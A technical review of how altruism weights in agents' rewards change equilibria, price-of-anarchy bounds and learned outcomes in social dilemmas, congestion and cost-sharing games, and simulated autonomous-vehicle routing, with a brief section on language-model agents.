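In one common version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A selfish player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so two selfish players get a total of 2 instead of 6, a ratio of 3.

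Against a cooperator, a player with altruism weight α gets 3 + 3α from cooperating and 5 from defecting, so cooperating is at least as good once α reaches 2/3. Against a defector, the player gets 5α from cooperating and 1 + α from defecting, so the threshold is 1/4. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (Hashidate, 2026) derives general formulas that give the same thresholds for these payoffs.

| Altruism weight | Pure equilibria | Payoffs | Optimum divided by worst pure equilibrium |
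|---|---|---|---|
| α below 1/4 | Both defect | 1 and 1 | 3 |
| α between 1/4 and 2/3 | One cooperates, one defects | 0 and 5 | 1.2 |
| α above 2/3 | Both cooperate | 3 and 3 | 1 |

Above 2/3, cooperation is better whatever the partner does, so mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium, and gradual learning reaches it from every starting point. The worst-case ratio and the average ratio both fall from 3 to 1.

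Between the two thresholds, each player does better by doing the opposite of its partner. At α = 0.5, if the partner cooperates, cooperating is worth 4.5 and defecting 5. If the partner defects, cooperating is worth 2.5 and defecting 1.5. The game also has a mixed equilibrium, in which each player cooperates with probability (4α − 1)/(1 + α), or 2/3 at α = 0.5. Hashidate describes this range through the mixed equilibrium, so cooperation appears to rise smoothly from 0 to 1. If mixed equilibria count, the worst-case ratio also falls gradually at first, from 3 at α = 1/4 to 1.43 at α = 0.4, then levels off at 1.2 at about α = 0.49.

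However, learners don't stay at the mixed equilibrium. Under gradient ascent, any gap between the two players' probabilities of cooperating widens until one always cooperates and the other always defects. The pair's total payoff rises from 2 to 5, so a learning curve that shows only the total would look like a large success, even though the cooperator's payoff falls from 1 to 0.

### How the definition of a dilemma favours altruists

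In this Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who switches to cooperation always raises the pair's total, either from 2 to 5 or from 5 to 6. Willis and colleagues require this in their definition of a Markov social dilemma, which unfolds over many steps. The group must do better when an agent cooperates than when it defects, whatever the others do.

Under that requirement, if each agent chooses between one cooperative and one selfish policy, fully altruistic agents (α = 1) always choose the cooperative one because they aim to maximize the group total. The only equilibrium is for everyone to cooperate, and no other combination of policies has a higher total. The definition therefore guarantees a price of anarchy of 1 at α = 1 before anyone trains an agent.

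It also excludes the games in which altruism creates a trap. In the six-resource congestion game and the cost-sharing game with two facilities, the first player to leave the bad arrangement raises the social cost. A test suite limited to dilemmas of this kind would exclude both games, so more seeds or longer training would not reveal the harm.

Xu and colleagues use a looser definition, which requires that mutual cooperation beat both the other symmetric outcome and the average of the two unequal payoffs, and that players have some reason not to cooperate. It admits the Stag Hunt and also a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 4, 3 and 0 in place of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Changing these two payoffs makes the worst-case bound and the learned outcomes disagree. A lone cooperator now lowers the total from 6 to 5, so mutual defection remains an equilibrium at α = 1, and the worst pure-equilibrium ratio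 is 8/6, or 1.33, at both α = 0 and α = 1. Gradient learners with α = 1 still reach mutual cooperation from 87.5% of starting points, which lowers the average ratio from 1.33 to 1.03.

In this second version, a player loses more by cooperating with a defector than it gains by exploiting a cooperator. Hashidate finds that in such games a cooperative and an uncooperative equilibrium can coexist when players know only their own altruism. This can happen even if they share correct beliefs about how altruistic others tend to be.

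Both kinds of summary can hide what happens in an individual game. Suppose a class contains only the first Prisoner's Dilemma and the six-resource congestion game. Counting pure equilibria, its price of anarchy is 3 at α = 0, because of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and 2.8 at α = 1, because of the congestion game. The class seems to improve slightly, although the Prisoner's Dilemma has improved from 3 to 1 and the congestion game has worsened from 1 to 2.8. Under gradual learning from random starting points, the average ratio over the two games falls from 2 to below 1.02. Both figures suggest an improvement, which would mislead a designer whose system resembles the congestion game.

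### The altruism needed to make an optimum stable

*Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011) measures how much altruism a game needs for a social optimum to become an equilibrium. It adds *a* times total welfare to each player's payoff and defines the selfishness level as the smallest *a* at which some social optimum is a pure Nash equilibrium. (In a few games with infinitely many strategies, any larger *a* works but the level itself does not.) Because total welfare already includes the player's own payoff, α = *a*/(1+*a*). The first Prisoner's Dilemma has a selfishness level of 2, or α = 2/3.

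The level depends only on the optimum and the ways of leaving it. A player who would gain by leaving stays if

$$\alpha \;\ge\; \frac{\text{own gain from leaving}}{\text{harm to the others}}.$$

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who stops cooperating gains 2, and its partner loses 3. If several departures are profitable, the one with the largest ratio determines the level. If there are several optima, the one that needs the least altruism determines it.

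This measure concerns only the best equilibrium. The Stag Hunt, the six-resource game and the ten-player cost-sharing game all have a selfishness level of 0. In the cost-sharing game, this is because sharing the cheap facility is already an equilibrium for selfish players. But at α = 0.5, staying at the facility that costs 20 times as much becomes an equilibrium too. Apt and Schäfer considered requiring every equilibrium to be optimal, but judged that this stricter version isn't always meaningful. The cost-sharing game shows one difficulty with it. The requirement holds at α = 0 but fails at α = 0.5, so finding the smallest weight that satisfies it doesn't guarantee that larger weights will too.

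Apt and Schäfer also prove that a game's selfishness level and its price of stability can vary independently. In their example, mutual cooperation gives each player 1, a lone cooperator gets 0, and a lone defector gets 1 + *x*, with *x* between 0 and 1. Defecting gains a player *x* and lowers its partner's payoff by 1, so the α needed to stabilise cooperation is *x*. This level of altruism is the same whether mutual defection gives each player 1/2, which leaves selfish players half as well off as they could be, or 1/100, which leaves them a hundredth as well off.

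In a public goods game, each of *n* players decides how much to contribute to a fund. The fund multiplies the contributions by *c*, where *c* is greater than 1 and less than *n*, and pays the result out equally. Converting Apt and Schäfer's formula gives

$$\alpha = \frac{n-c}{c\,(n-1)}.$$

If the fund doubles contributions, the threshold is 0.33 for four players and 0.42 for seven, and it approaches 0.5 as the group grows. Above the threshold, contributing is better whatever the others do, so full contribution is both the best and the worst equilibrium, and gradual learning also leads to it.

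The selfishness level can overstate how much altruism a group needs. Apt and Schäfer find an infinite level for the Tragedy of the Commons, which corresponds to α = 1. Suppose seven herders each choose how heavily to graze a pasture, and each earns its own grazing multiplied by 1 minus everyone's total grazing. At the optimum, a slight increase in one herder's grazing barely changes the group's total earnings but clearly benefits that herder, so any α below 1 leaves some overgrazing. Yet the loss may be small. Selfish herders together earn 44% of the best possible total, herders with α = 0.4 earn 88%, and herders with α = 0.9 earn 99.8%.

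### Thresholds in simulated environments

Willis and colleagues adapted this idea to environments too complex to solve on paper. Their self-interest level is the largest share of its own reward that an agent can keep while cooperation is still worthwhile for everyone. This measure is more demanding than Apt and Schäfer's because Willis and colleagues look for a point at which even groups trained to be selfish switch to cooperation.

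Willis and colleagues first trained agents without shared rewards, adding one player at a time. They then increased the shared portion in steps, training for 9,000 episodes at each step. Their estimate is the lowest level of sharing at which the group's total reward was not statistically worse than the best they measured. They argue that if groups that start out selfish still learn to cooperate, cooperative outcomes are probably the only ones at which learning can settle.

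| α | Commons Harvest, mean total | Clean Up, mean total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 208 | |
| 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.4 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.5 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.6 | 524 | 4,289 |
| 0.75 | | 4,313 |

On the common scale, the estimated threshold is between 0.33 and 0.4 in Commons Harvest and between 0.4 and 0.5 in Clean Up. This difference depends on the cut-off for significance. Willis and colleagues counted a result as worse if its p-value was below 0.1, and the Clean Up result at α = 0.4 had a p-value of 0.06. With the more usual cut-off of 0.05, both environments would have had the same estimated range.

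The agents' earlier training also affected the result. Agents that had trained alone, and so had never played selfishly against others, learned to cooperate at weights slightly below the estimated threshold, though more slowly. Willis and colleagues still recommend training at the threshold because a group trained below it might get stuck in a selfish equilibrium.

Their third environment, Externality Mushrooms, turned out not to be a dilemma, although it looked like one. Agents can eat red mushrooms, which reward only the eater, or green ones, which share a reward among everybody. Eating either kind makes more of it grow, so even a selfish agent does better in the long run by eating green ones. The five agents didn't learn this when they all trained together from the start, only when they joined one at a time. An experimenter who used only the first method could easily have blamed the selfish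 agents' failure on their incentives instead of their training.

### What the test suites contain

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced sequential social dilemmas, the type of environment that most of this research uses. In these environments, an agent has to learn a cooperative way of behaving over many steps, rather than choosing a single cooperative action as in a matrix game. The first two were Gathering, where agents collect fruit, and Wolfpack, where they hunt. Selfish learners behaved differently depending on features of the environment such as the supply of resources.

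*SocialJax* (2025) is a newer suite of these dilemmas, including public goods and shared resources. It compares the average reward for cooperating with the average reward for defecting as the number of cooperating partners changes. It also provides a baseline with social value orientation, a psychology term for how a person weighs others' results against their own.

Melting Pot covers a wider range. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) aims to cover the full breadth of strategic situations that researchers commonly study, with two to sixteen players. *marl-jax* (2023) reports that the second version has 50 environments and more than 256 test scenarios. *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) uses six of the environments: Stag Hunt, Chicken, Prisoner's Dilemma,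 Clean Up and two coordination games.

The effect of a prosocial reward would differ greatly among these. In a pure coordination game, where all players receive the same payoff, the altruism weight multiplies every reward by the same number and leaves the equilibria unchanged. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the weight can replace the only equilibrium with a better one. An average over a broad suite would therefore probably show a smaller benefit than an average over Clean Up and Commons Harvest, the two environments used repeatedly in the studies of prosocial rewards described earlier.

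### Prosocial agents in congestion games

Experimenters have also trained prosocial agents in routing games, which are much closer to the games in the theorems. *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues, 2025) simulated 22 drivers who choose between two routes. After the drivers had settled on the shorter route, the experimenters replaced ten of them with learning cars. Each car's reward depended on its own travel time and on how much its presence delayed others.

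Everyone taking the shorter route is both the only equilibrium and the optimum. Psarou and colleagues checked all 1,024 combinations of the ten cars' choices, and this held for every positive social weight they tested, up to 100. The price of anarchy is therefore 1 with or without the social reward. Selfish cars still failed to learn the optimum. Across three learning algorithms, they averaged 62–66 seconds, while cars with the social reward averaged 57–60. Human drivers' times also fell with the social reward, from 62–70 seconds to about 51–52.

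In this case the social reward improved learning without changing the equilibria. It was also very strong. The formula converts the delay to each other car into a number between −1 and 1, and the main experiments multiplied the sum of these numbers by 200. With times in seconds, a 20-second delay to one car counts the same as 200 seconds of the agent's own travel, equivalent to an α of 10.

The same study found little effect on the real street network of Saint-Arnoult, where ten of 111 drivers were learning cars. With a social weight of 0.3 covering all drivers, total travel time fell from 27,494 to 27,489 seconds. This 0.02% drop is smaller than the standard deviation of 16 seconds for selfish cars.

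A year later, Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*. They simulated 1,035 vehicles in Ingolstadt and 523 in Provins, each with four possible routes. Their reward penalizes a car for its own travel time plus β times the delay it causes everyone else, which they measure by rerunning the simulation without that car. The travel times in the rerun don't depend on the route the car would have chosen, so β is the same as α if the other drivers' choices are fixed.

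In Ingolstadt, average travel time fell by 0.5% when selfish learning cars were introduced as 40% of traffic, and by 0.9% when the learning cars had α = 0.1. At α = 0.2 it fell by only about 0.4%, slightly less than with selfish cars. In Provins, larger weights also eventually lengthened overall travel times. The results come from three seeds, and the standard deviation of about 0.4 percentage points is as large as the gain from altruism. Some of that variation may have affected selfish and prosocial runs equally, which would make the comparison more reliable than it looks.

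The loss at higher weights doesn't confirm the rising bound for congestion games, because Psarou and colleagues didn't calculate the equilibria of the two road networks. The cars may have reached a worse equilibrium or learned less well. The second explanation is plausible because the social term adds up changes in the travel times of hundreds of vehicles, which makes the reward noisier. An experimenter could distinguish the two by checking whether any car could still improve its own altruistic objective after training.

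Psarou and colleagues also cite earlier work in which Grunitzki and colleagues trained drivers on the difference each one made to the whole system. This corresponds to α = 1 and can produce lower average travel times than selfish training. None of these experiments involves cost sharing, where the worst-case bound rises most steeply. Simulating a cost-sharing game with one cheap and one expensive facility would be easy and would directly test how often altruistic learners get stuck using the expensive one.

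### New partners and new environments

A group may cooperate well only because its members trained together. Melting Pot tests for this by placing agents with unfamiliar ones. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) calls the agents under test the focal population and the unfamiliar ones the background population. The focal agents already know the environment from training and can't learn anything further during the test. A good result is therefore evidence about new partners but not about new environments.

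The studies described here offer only limited evidence of this kind for prosocial rewards. McKee and colleagues found that varied populations generalise better, which supports diversity more directly than it supports a high α. Willis and colleagues took policies from separate training runs, one selfish and one with shared rewards, combined them in every possible proportion, and ran each mixture for 225 episodes.

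In Commons Harvest, each additional cooperative policy raised the group's total, so the benefit persisted when partners changed, but an individual agent always earned more with the selfish policy. In Clean Up, the total jumped when the number of cooperators rose from one to two, because at least two agents must clean at once to reduce the pollution. A single prosocial agent among strangers would have achieved much less than its results in its own group suggest.

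Transfer to a new environment is harder still, because the most useful weight changes. The thresholds are about 0.33–0.5 in Commons Harvest and Clean Up and 0.67 in the first Prisoner's Dilemma, while 0.1 was the best of the weights tested for the Ingolstadt cars. A designer who tuned α in Clean Up and then used that value for routing could lengthen journeys. The number of agents can also matter, since Mohamed and colleagues' nine-agent groups collapsed in Commons Harvest.

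### Language-model agents

The agents in all these experiments learned from numerical rewards in the environment where they then had to act. An agent built on a large language model gets its concern for others from its earlier training and its prompt, not from an α that someone sets. The thresholds and averages above therefore can't predict how it will behave in a shared commons, a public goods game or a negotiation.

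A developer could try to infer α from the agent's choices. In a single round of the first Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating with a known cooperator implies an α of at least 2/3, and defecting against a known defector implies an α of at most 1/4. No single α fits an agent that does both. Such an agent is reciprocating, so a theorem that assumes a fixed altruism weight doesn't apply to it.

The same difficulty affects regret. Suppose two agents cooperate in every round and get 3 each. Measured by its own payoff, each agent has a regret of 2 per round, because always defecting would have earned it 5 against the same play. At α = 1 it has no regret, because defecting would have lowered the pair's total from 6 to 5. In general, the regret per round is 2 − 3α up to α = 2/3 and zero above that. A regret figure for a language-model agent therefore means little unless the experimenter states the objective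 used to compute it.

In this game, an agent can't combine frequent cooperation with low selfish regret. Each round of cooperation lowers its payoff by at least 1 compared with defection, so its rate of cooperation must approach zero if its average selfish regret does. But the calculation holds the partner's choices fixed, so it ignores retaliation, and in a repeated game the agent may cooperate to avoid it. Testing for this would require both partners that respond to defection and partners that don't. A change to the model or the prompt could alter the result, so the developer would have to repeat the test with each new version.

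## When altruists share a system with selfish agents

A developer can give its own agents a prosocial reward term, but it usually can't choose the goals of the people and other agents around them. Self-driving cars, for example, will share roads with commuters who want to get to work quickly. Most of the bounds so far assume that every player has the same altruism weight, so they don't cover such mixtures. They also compare altruists with the optimum, not with the selfish agents the developer could deploy instead.

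### Comparing altruists with selfish agents

The perversity index is the largest ratio, over a class of games, of social cost with some altruists present to social cost in the same game with everyone selfish. If a share *q* of the players are altruists, it is

$$\mathrm{PI}(\mathcal{G},q) = \sup_{G\in\mathcal{G}} \frac{\text{social cost of } G \text{ at its worst equilibrium with a share } q \text{ of altruists}}{\text{social cost of } G \text{ at equilibrium with everyone selfish}}.$$

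In *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, Brown (2020) studies this index for traffic made up of a continuum of tiny users, where every selfish equilibrium has the same social cost. With a few large players, selfish equilibria can differ in social cost, so an analyst has to choose which one's cost to use in the denominator.

The perversity index can reveal harm that the price of anarchy does not show. In the two-game class from the previous section (a Prisoner's Dilemma and the six-resource congestion game), full altruism lowers the price of anarchy from 3 to 2.8. But it also makes the worst pure equilibrium of the congestion game 2.8 times as costly, so the perversity index is 2.8.

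Like the price of anarchy, the perversity index changes if every trip takes a fixed amount longer, even though nobody changes route. The extra time can't make a harmful effect appear beneficial, but it does distort the ratio. Reporting the difference in travel time alongside the ratio avoids this distortion.

Rescaling one player's payoffs can also change the price of anarchy, as Shilov, Nax and Bolognani (2026) show in *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness*. A Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1 reproduces the numbers in their example. Selfish players both defect for a total of 4, while mutual cooperation would bring 6, so the price of anarchy is 3/2. If player 1's payoffs triple, both players still defect, and their total becomes 6 + 2 = 8. The highest possible total is now 12 + 1 = 13, when only player 1 defects, so the price of anarchy becomes 13/8.

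Shilov and colleagues propose multiplying payoffs instead of adding them, with each payoff measured as a surplus over a baseline outcome in which the player gets nothing. In the example, the ratio of the products is (3×3)/(2×2) = 9/4, and tripling player 1's payoffs leaves it unchanged because both products triple. Unlike a sum, a product also falls to zero if one player gets nothing, as the poorest prosocial agent did in one of the Clean Up experiments.

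This invariance is less useful for altruists, because their behaviour depends on the units. With the original payoffs, two players with α = 1 both cooperate. Suppose player 1's payoffs triple before either player adds the altruistic term. Player 1 then loses three points by cooperating and gives player 2 only two, so player 1 defects, while player 2 still cooperates. Choosing an altruism weight therefore means choosing how to compare different agents' rewards. If every agent's outcome is measured in a common unit, such as seconds of travel time, the plain sum remains a reasonable measure.

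### Half altruistic, half selfish

Brown considers series-parallel networks, which one can build from single roads by joining smaller networks end to end or side by side. All traffic has the same start and destination. A share *q* of it has α = 1, and the rest is selfish. If delays are polynomials of degree at most *p* in the amount of traffic, the perversity index is

$$\mathrm{PI} = 1 + p\,\min(q,\,1-q).$$

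The index is 1, meaning no harm, when everyone is selfish or everyone is altruistic. It peaks at 1 + *p*/2 when the traffic splits evenly.

| Degree of the delays, *p* | Price of anarchy, everyone selfish | Perversity index, half altruistic | Altruist shares at which the perversity index is higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.33 | 1.5 | 33% to 67% |
| 2 | 1.63 | 2 | 31% to 69% |
| 3 | 1.90 | 2.5 | 30% to 70% |
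| 4 | 2.15 | 3 | 29% to 71% |

According to the paper's abstract, the harm exceeds the all-selfish price of anarchy for any nontrivial share of altruists, but the proof shows this only for sufficiently steep delays. With 10% altruists, its formula requires delays of degree about 8,000, far steeper than those on any realistic road.

The bound for a minority of altruists follows from how much delay an altruist will accept. With delays of degree *p*, the delay that a driver causes others on a road is at most *p* times the driver's own delay there. An altruist may therefore avoid a fast road for one that takes up to *p* + 1 times as long. Brown combines this with an earlier result that selfish drivers do no worse when others become altruistic. If everyone's travel time was Λ before the change, the average afterwards is at most

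$$(1-q)\Lambda + q(p+1)\Lambda = (1+pq)\Lambda.$$

In this argument, all the harm falls on the altruists only because selfish drivers are free to use every road. If some selfish drivers could use only one road, altruists who moved onto it would slow them down.

For a selfish minority, the bound is 1 + *p*(1−*q*). Traffic reaches the optimum when every agent is altruistic, and a small selfish group can move it only a limited distance from there.

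### Three roads

Brown uses three parallel roads to prove that the bound is exact. For linear delays and an even split, the roads are as follows:

- The back road always takes 2.
- The bridge takes twice the share of all traffic that uses it.
- The motorway always takes 1, but altruists can't use it, perhaps because self-driving cars lack approval for it.

If everyone is selfish, the group without access to the motorway takes the bridge, which then has half the traffic and a travel time of 1. The others take the motorway, and the average travel time is 1.

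Now suppose the group without access is altruistic. Another driver on the bridge would face a delay of 1 and add a total of 1 to the delays of those already there. An altruist counts both, for a total of 2, and is therefore willing to take the back road, which also takes 2. If all the altruists do so and the selfish drivers fill the bridge, the altruists take 2 and the selfish drivers take 1, for an average of 1.5.

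With these exact delays, the average delay is 1.5 only in the worst of many equilibria. Altruists are indifferent between the bridge and the back road, and selfish drivers between the bridge and the motorway, so the average can be anything from 1 to 1.5. The harm may therefore be an unlikely worst case.

That defence fails if the motorway's travel time changes slightly, to 1.01. Selfish drivers then prefer the bridge until its share of traffic reaches 0.505, while altruists leave once the share exceeds 0.5, so selfish drivers replace any altruists still on the bridge. In the only equilibrium, every altruist takes the back road and every selfish driver takes the bridge, and the average travel time is 1.5. If everyone were selfish, the average would be 1.01.

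Any learning process that reaches equilibrium in this game therefore does worse with altruists than without them, wherever it starts, because the game with altruists has no better equilibrium.

The outcome is very sensitive to the motorway's delay:

| Motorway delay | Optimum | Everyone selfish | Half altruistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 to 1.5 |
| 1.01 | 1.005 | 1.01 | 1.5 |
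| 1.25 | 1.125 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

At a delay of 0.99, the altruists do no harm. If that delay increases by 2%, they raise the average by almost half. Once it exceeds 1.5, they lower the average, because selfish drivers would otherwise crowd the bridge badly.

The harm can also appear with few altruists. Suppose they make up 10% of the traffic and the motorway takes 1.01. They all take the back road, selfish drivers replace them on the bridge, and the average rises from 1.01 to 1.11. The selfish drivers still take 1.01, so the altruists' sacrifice benefits nobody.

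With an even split, the harm disappears if the altruists' α is below about 0.98, because they then stay on the bridge and the average remains 1.01. These altruists can still end up worse off in a network with a faster back road, but they lose less. If the back road takes 1 + α, they leave the bridge at the same point as before, and the average becomes 1 + α/2.

Here, a little altruism in every driver works much better than a lot in half of them. If all drivers have α = 0.01, those with access to the motorway are just willing to leave the bridge to the others, and the average falls to the optimum of 1.005. But this requires the commuters to care somewhat about others, and a car developer doesn't set their goals.

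The developer could instead make its cars anticipate how commuters will respond, which researchers call Stackelberg routing. Altruists in this model treat everyone else's route as fixed, so each sees no benefit in returning to the bridge. But if the whole fleet committed to the bridge, almost all the selfish drivers would switch to the motorway, and the average would fall to 1.01.

### When altruists do no harm

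The three-road example depends on altruists having fewer roads to choose from. Brown reports that an earlier theorem by Brown and Marden gives a perversity index of exactly 1 for parallel roads open to everyone, so altruists never raise the social cost of such a network. If the altruists in the example could use the motorway at a delay of 1.01, they would all take it, and the average would be 1.005 instead of 1.5.

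Chen and Kempe (2008) prove in *Altruism, selfishness, and spite in traffic routing* that, for the same kind of network, the price of anarchy is at most 1 divided by the average altruism weight. If half the traffic has α = 1 and half has α = 0, the social cost is at most twice the optimum, however steeply delays rise with traffic. For more complicated networks, they prove only a similar bound that uses the lowest weight of any driver instead of the average. If everyone has at least α = 0.5, the cost is again at most twice the optimum, but if even one group of drivers has α = 0, the bound gives no limit.

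*Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Hill and Brown, 2024) extends the no-harm result from parallel roads to series-parallel networks. It proves that a larger share of altruists never raises the social cost if every route is open to everyone.

The second condition rules out a disguised form of Braess's paradox, in which adding a road slows everyone down. Suppose drivers choose twice in a row between a road that slows with traffic and one with a constant delay. If a rule prevents them from taking the constant-delay road both times, the three remaining routes work like the network in Braess's original example. Hill and Brown report that altruists can do harm in networks that break either condition.

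They prove this by considering what happens when a few selfish drivers become altruists. Traffic then shifts from selfish drivers' routes to altruists' routes. Altruists with a full choice already use the routes where an extra driver adds least to the social cost, so the shift can't raise that cost. In the three-road example, altruists lack a full choice. When they leave the bridge, selfish drivers move there from the motorway. An extra driver on the bridge adds 2 to the social cost, compared with 1.01 on the motorway.

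Altruists can do harm in networks that aren't series-parallel, even when every route is open to everyone. In *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents*, Yi and Wei (2026) study individual networks instead of the worst one in a class, and derive conditions under which adding fully altruistic vehicles lowers, raises or doesn't change the social cost. An engineer who knows the network can therefore check for harm before deploying the vehicles.

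Yi and Wei also prove that all equilibria have the same social cost if each road's delay is a constant plus a positive multiple of its traffic raised to a power, with the same power for every road. A formula that traffic engineers commonly use has this form. On these networks, the average social cost after learning therefore equals the worst-case equilibrium cost whenever learning reaches an equilibrium.

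Central control doesn't necessarily help either. Yi and Wei show that when travel times are convex, a planner that routes all the autonomous vehicles to minimise social cost reaches the same outcome as if the vehicles chose independently. The planner in their model chooses at the same time as the human drivers, so it can't commit to routes first and let the drivers respond.

### A few large players

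For a finite number of players with different altruism weights, Chen and colleagues bound the price of anarchy of linear congestion games in terms of the highest weight, $\alpha_{\max}$, and the lowest, $\alpha_{\min}$:

$$\frac{5+2\alpha_{\max}+2\alpha_{\min}}{2-\alpha_{\max}+2\alpha_{\min}}.$$

If the weights range from 0 to 1, the bound is 7, compared with 2.5 when everyone is selfish and 3 when everyone is fully altruistic. A narrower range of 0.4 to 0.6 gives about 3.2.

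The figure of 7 is an upper limit and may be much too high. The proof applies the highest weight to the harm that players do by joining a resource and the lowest weight to the relief they give by leaving one. With weights from 0 to 1, this means treating every player as an altruist in one half of the calculation and as selfish in the other, although no real player behaves that way.

Replacing an altruist with a selfish player can eliminate a bad equilibrium. In the six-resource game, three altruists (α = 1) have an equilibrium in which they all take their long routes, with a social cost of 21. If Cat is selfish instead, she always takes her short route. Ann and Ben can then each lower the social cost by taking their short routes too, whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is the optimum, with a social cost of 7.5.

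The same thing happens in the cost-sharing game in which ten players share a facility that costs 20 when another costs 1. If all ten have α = 0.5, none has a reason to leave. If one of them is selfish, it moves to the cheaper facility. The group is then paying for both, so further moves don't raise the social cost, and the remaining altruists follow one by one. Mixing selfish agents with altruists therefore lets the players escape a bad equilibrium in these two games, although it does harm in the three-road example.

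Chen and colleagues also prove a more favourable bound for linear congestion games in which each player picks one resource from the same set. If a share *q* of the players have α = 1 and the rest are selfish, the price of anarchy for pure equilibria is at most (4−2*q*)/(3−*q*). This bound falls from 1.33 with no altruists to 1.2 when half the players are altruists and 1 when all are. For valid utility games, the bound stays at 2 for any mixture of weights.

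Mixing altruists with selfish agents can also leave a game without any pure equilibrium. Hoefer and Skopalik, in *Altruism in Atomic Congestion Games*, give an example with two identical resources, three selfish players and one pure altruist (α = 1). Each resource has a delay of 4 with one user, 8 with two, 9 with three and 11 with four. When two players use each resource, the social cost is 32. The altruist then switches resources, because a three-to-one split lowers the social cost to 27 + 4 = 31. A selfish player on the crowded resource responds by moving to the other one, which cuts its own delay from 9 to 8. This restores the even split, and the cycle repeats.

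The cost in this cycle never exceeds 32, the cost of the all-selfish equilibrium, but a price of anarchy for pure equilibria doesn't cover the cycle because none of its states is an equilibrium. Hoefer and Skopalik show that such cycles can't occur when delays are linear. The game then has a potential function for any mixture of altruism weights, so players who make improving moves one at a time eventually reach an equilibrium.

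They also ask how many fully altruistic players it takes to make an optimum stable. Even approximating that number is computationally hard in networks. As with the selfishness level, reaching that number doesn't rule out worse equilibria.

### Simulated mixed traffic

The routing simulations described earlier found benefits in some cases and little effect or slight harm in others. In the two-route simulation by Psarou and colleagues, human drivers gained more from the social reward than the learning cars did. That fits the theory, in which altruists make sacrifices for others, but the equilibrium stayed the same, so the benefit came from better learning.

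These simulations give cars more information than the theory does. In the model that Psarou and colleagues use, a car chooses its route after seeing which routes earlier vehicles took, while human drivers adapt from day to day based on their past travel times. The theorems assume that everyone chooses at once and that the resulting traffic is in equilibrium.

The simulation software can represent many kinds of fleet. *Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics* (2025) considers rewards that range from minimising a car's own travel time to maximising others' delay. *RouteRL* (2025), which introduces the framework that Psarou and colleagues use, raises the open question of whether a large fleet can improve travel times for all drivers.

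The three-road example would be a useful test for such a simulator because the predicted harm doesn't depend on which equilibrium the cars reach. The theory assumes infinitely many drivers, each with a negligible effect on traffic, but 22 vehicles, as many as in the two-route simulation, are enough if the motorway takes 1.1. With 11 altruistic cars that can't use the motorway and 11 selfish drivers who can, the only pure equilibrium has an average travel time of 1.5, compared with about 1.10 if everyone is selfish. If the motorway takes 1.01, the test would need more than 200 vehicles. With too few vehicles, one extra car slows the bridge enough to keep selfish drivers on the motorway, so a better equilibrium also exists.

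## Which evidence a deployment decision should use

A developer deciding whether to give its agents a prosocial reward term needs to know how bad the outcome could get and how likely that is. Worst-case bounds give an upper limit on the loss, and training runs give an estimate of its probability. Supporters of each kind of evidence have serious objections to the other.

### The case for bounds

A bound applies to untested situations, from any starting point, as long as the players reach an equilibrium or have low regret.

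Chen and colleagues acknowledge the standard objection that players may never find a Nash equilibrium because finding one can be computationally very hard. They respond by proving most of their bounds for coarse equilibria. A coarse equilibrium is a probability distribution over joint outcomes under which no player expects to gain by committing in advance to one fixed strategy. Coarse equilibria include every Nash equilibrium and the long-run play of no-regret learners, so the bounds don't require players to find a Nash equilibrium.

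*Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* argues that this set is too broad. It proves that in some linear congestion games and valid utility games, every player can choose a strictly dominated strategy in every round and still have no regret in the long run. Such a strategy leaves its player worse off than some alternative would, whatever the others do. However, an adversary selects the learning algorithms in this proof, and an engineer is unlikely to build them by accident.

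A supporter of bounds can reply that including implausible behaviour makes a bound looser but not false. The same paper's other objection, that the textbook worst cases depend on exact ties, doesn't apply to the six-resource game when α is above 0.5.

Bounds are harder to defend when a real system breaks their assumptions, because outcomes can then be worse than the bound allows. Suppose a machine takes one second per job and needs a one-second reset between jobs. With *x* jobs the delay is 2*x* − 1 seconds, which is linear and always positive. But the constant term is negative, so the bound of 2.5 for selfish players doesn't apply. *Paradoxes* proves that no finite bound covers all games with delays of this kind.

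Outcomes can also be worse than the bound if agents learn in steps that are too large. If two identical roads each have a delay equal to their share of the traffic raised to the power *p*, an even split gives everyone a delay of $(1/2)^p$. If all drivers respond to yesterday's congestion by moving to the emptier road, the delay is 1, which is $2^p$ times the optimum. For *p* = 4 this ratio is 16, compared with a price of anarchy of 2.15. *Paradoxes* proves that standard learning algorithms can keep the average delay at this level indefinitely.

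Prosocial rewards could make such overreaction more likely. On these roads, a driver with α = 1 responds to *p* + 1 times as much delay as a selfish driver does. Unless the developer rescales the reward, this has the same effect as a larger learning step.

### The case for learned outcomes

Training runs test the agents the developer intends to deploy and can reveal failures that aren't equilibria, such as drivers who keep switching roads together. They also include influences that equilibrium analysis leaves out. Peysakhovich and Lerer point out that a neural network's design affects which policies are easy to learn, and therefore which equilibrium the agents reach. Panageas and Piliouras suggest that average-case analysis could explain why some games are easy in practice even though their price of anarchy is large.

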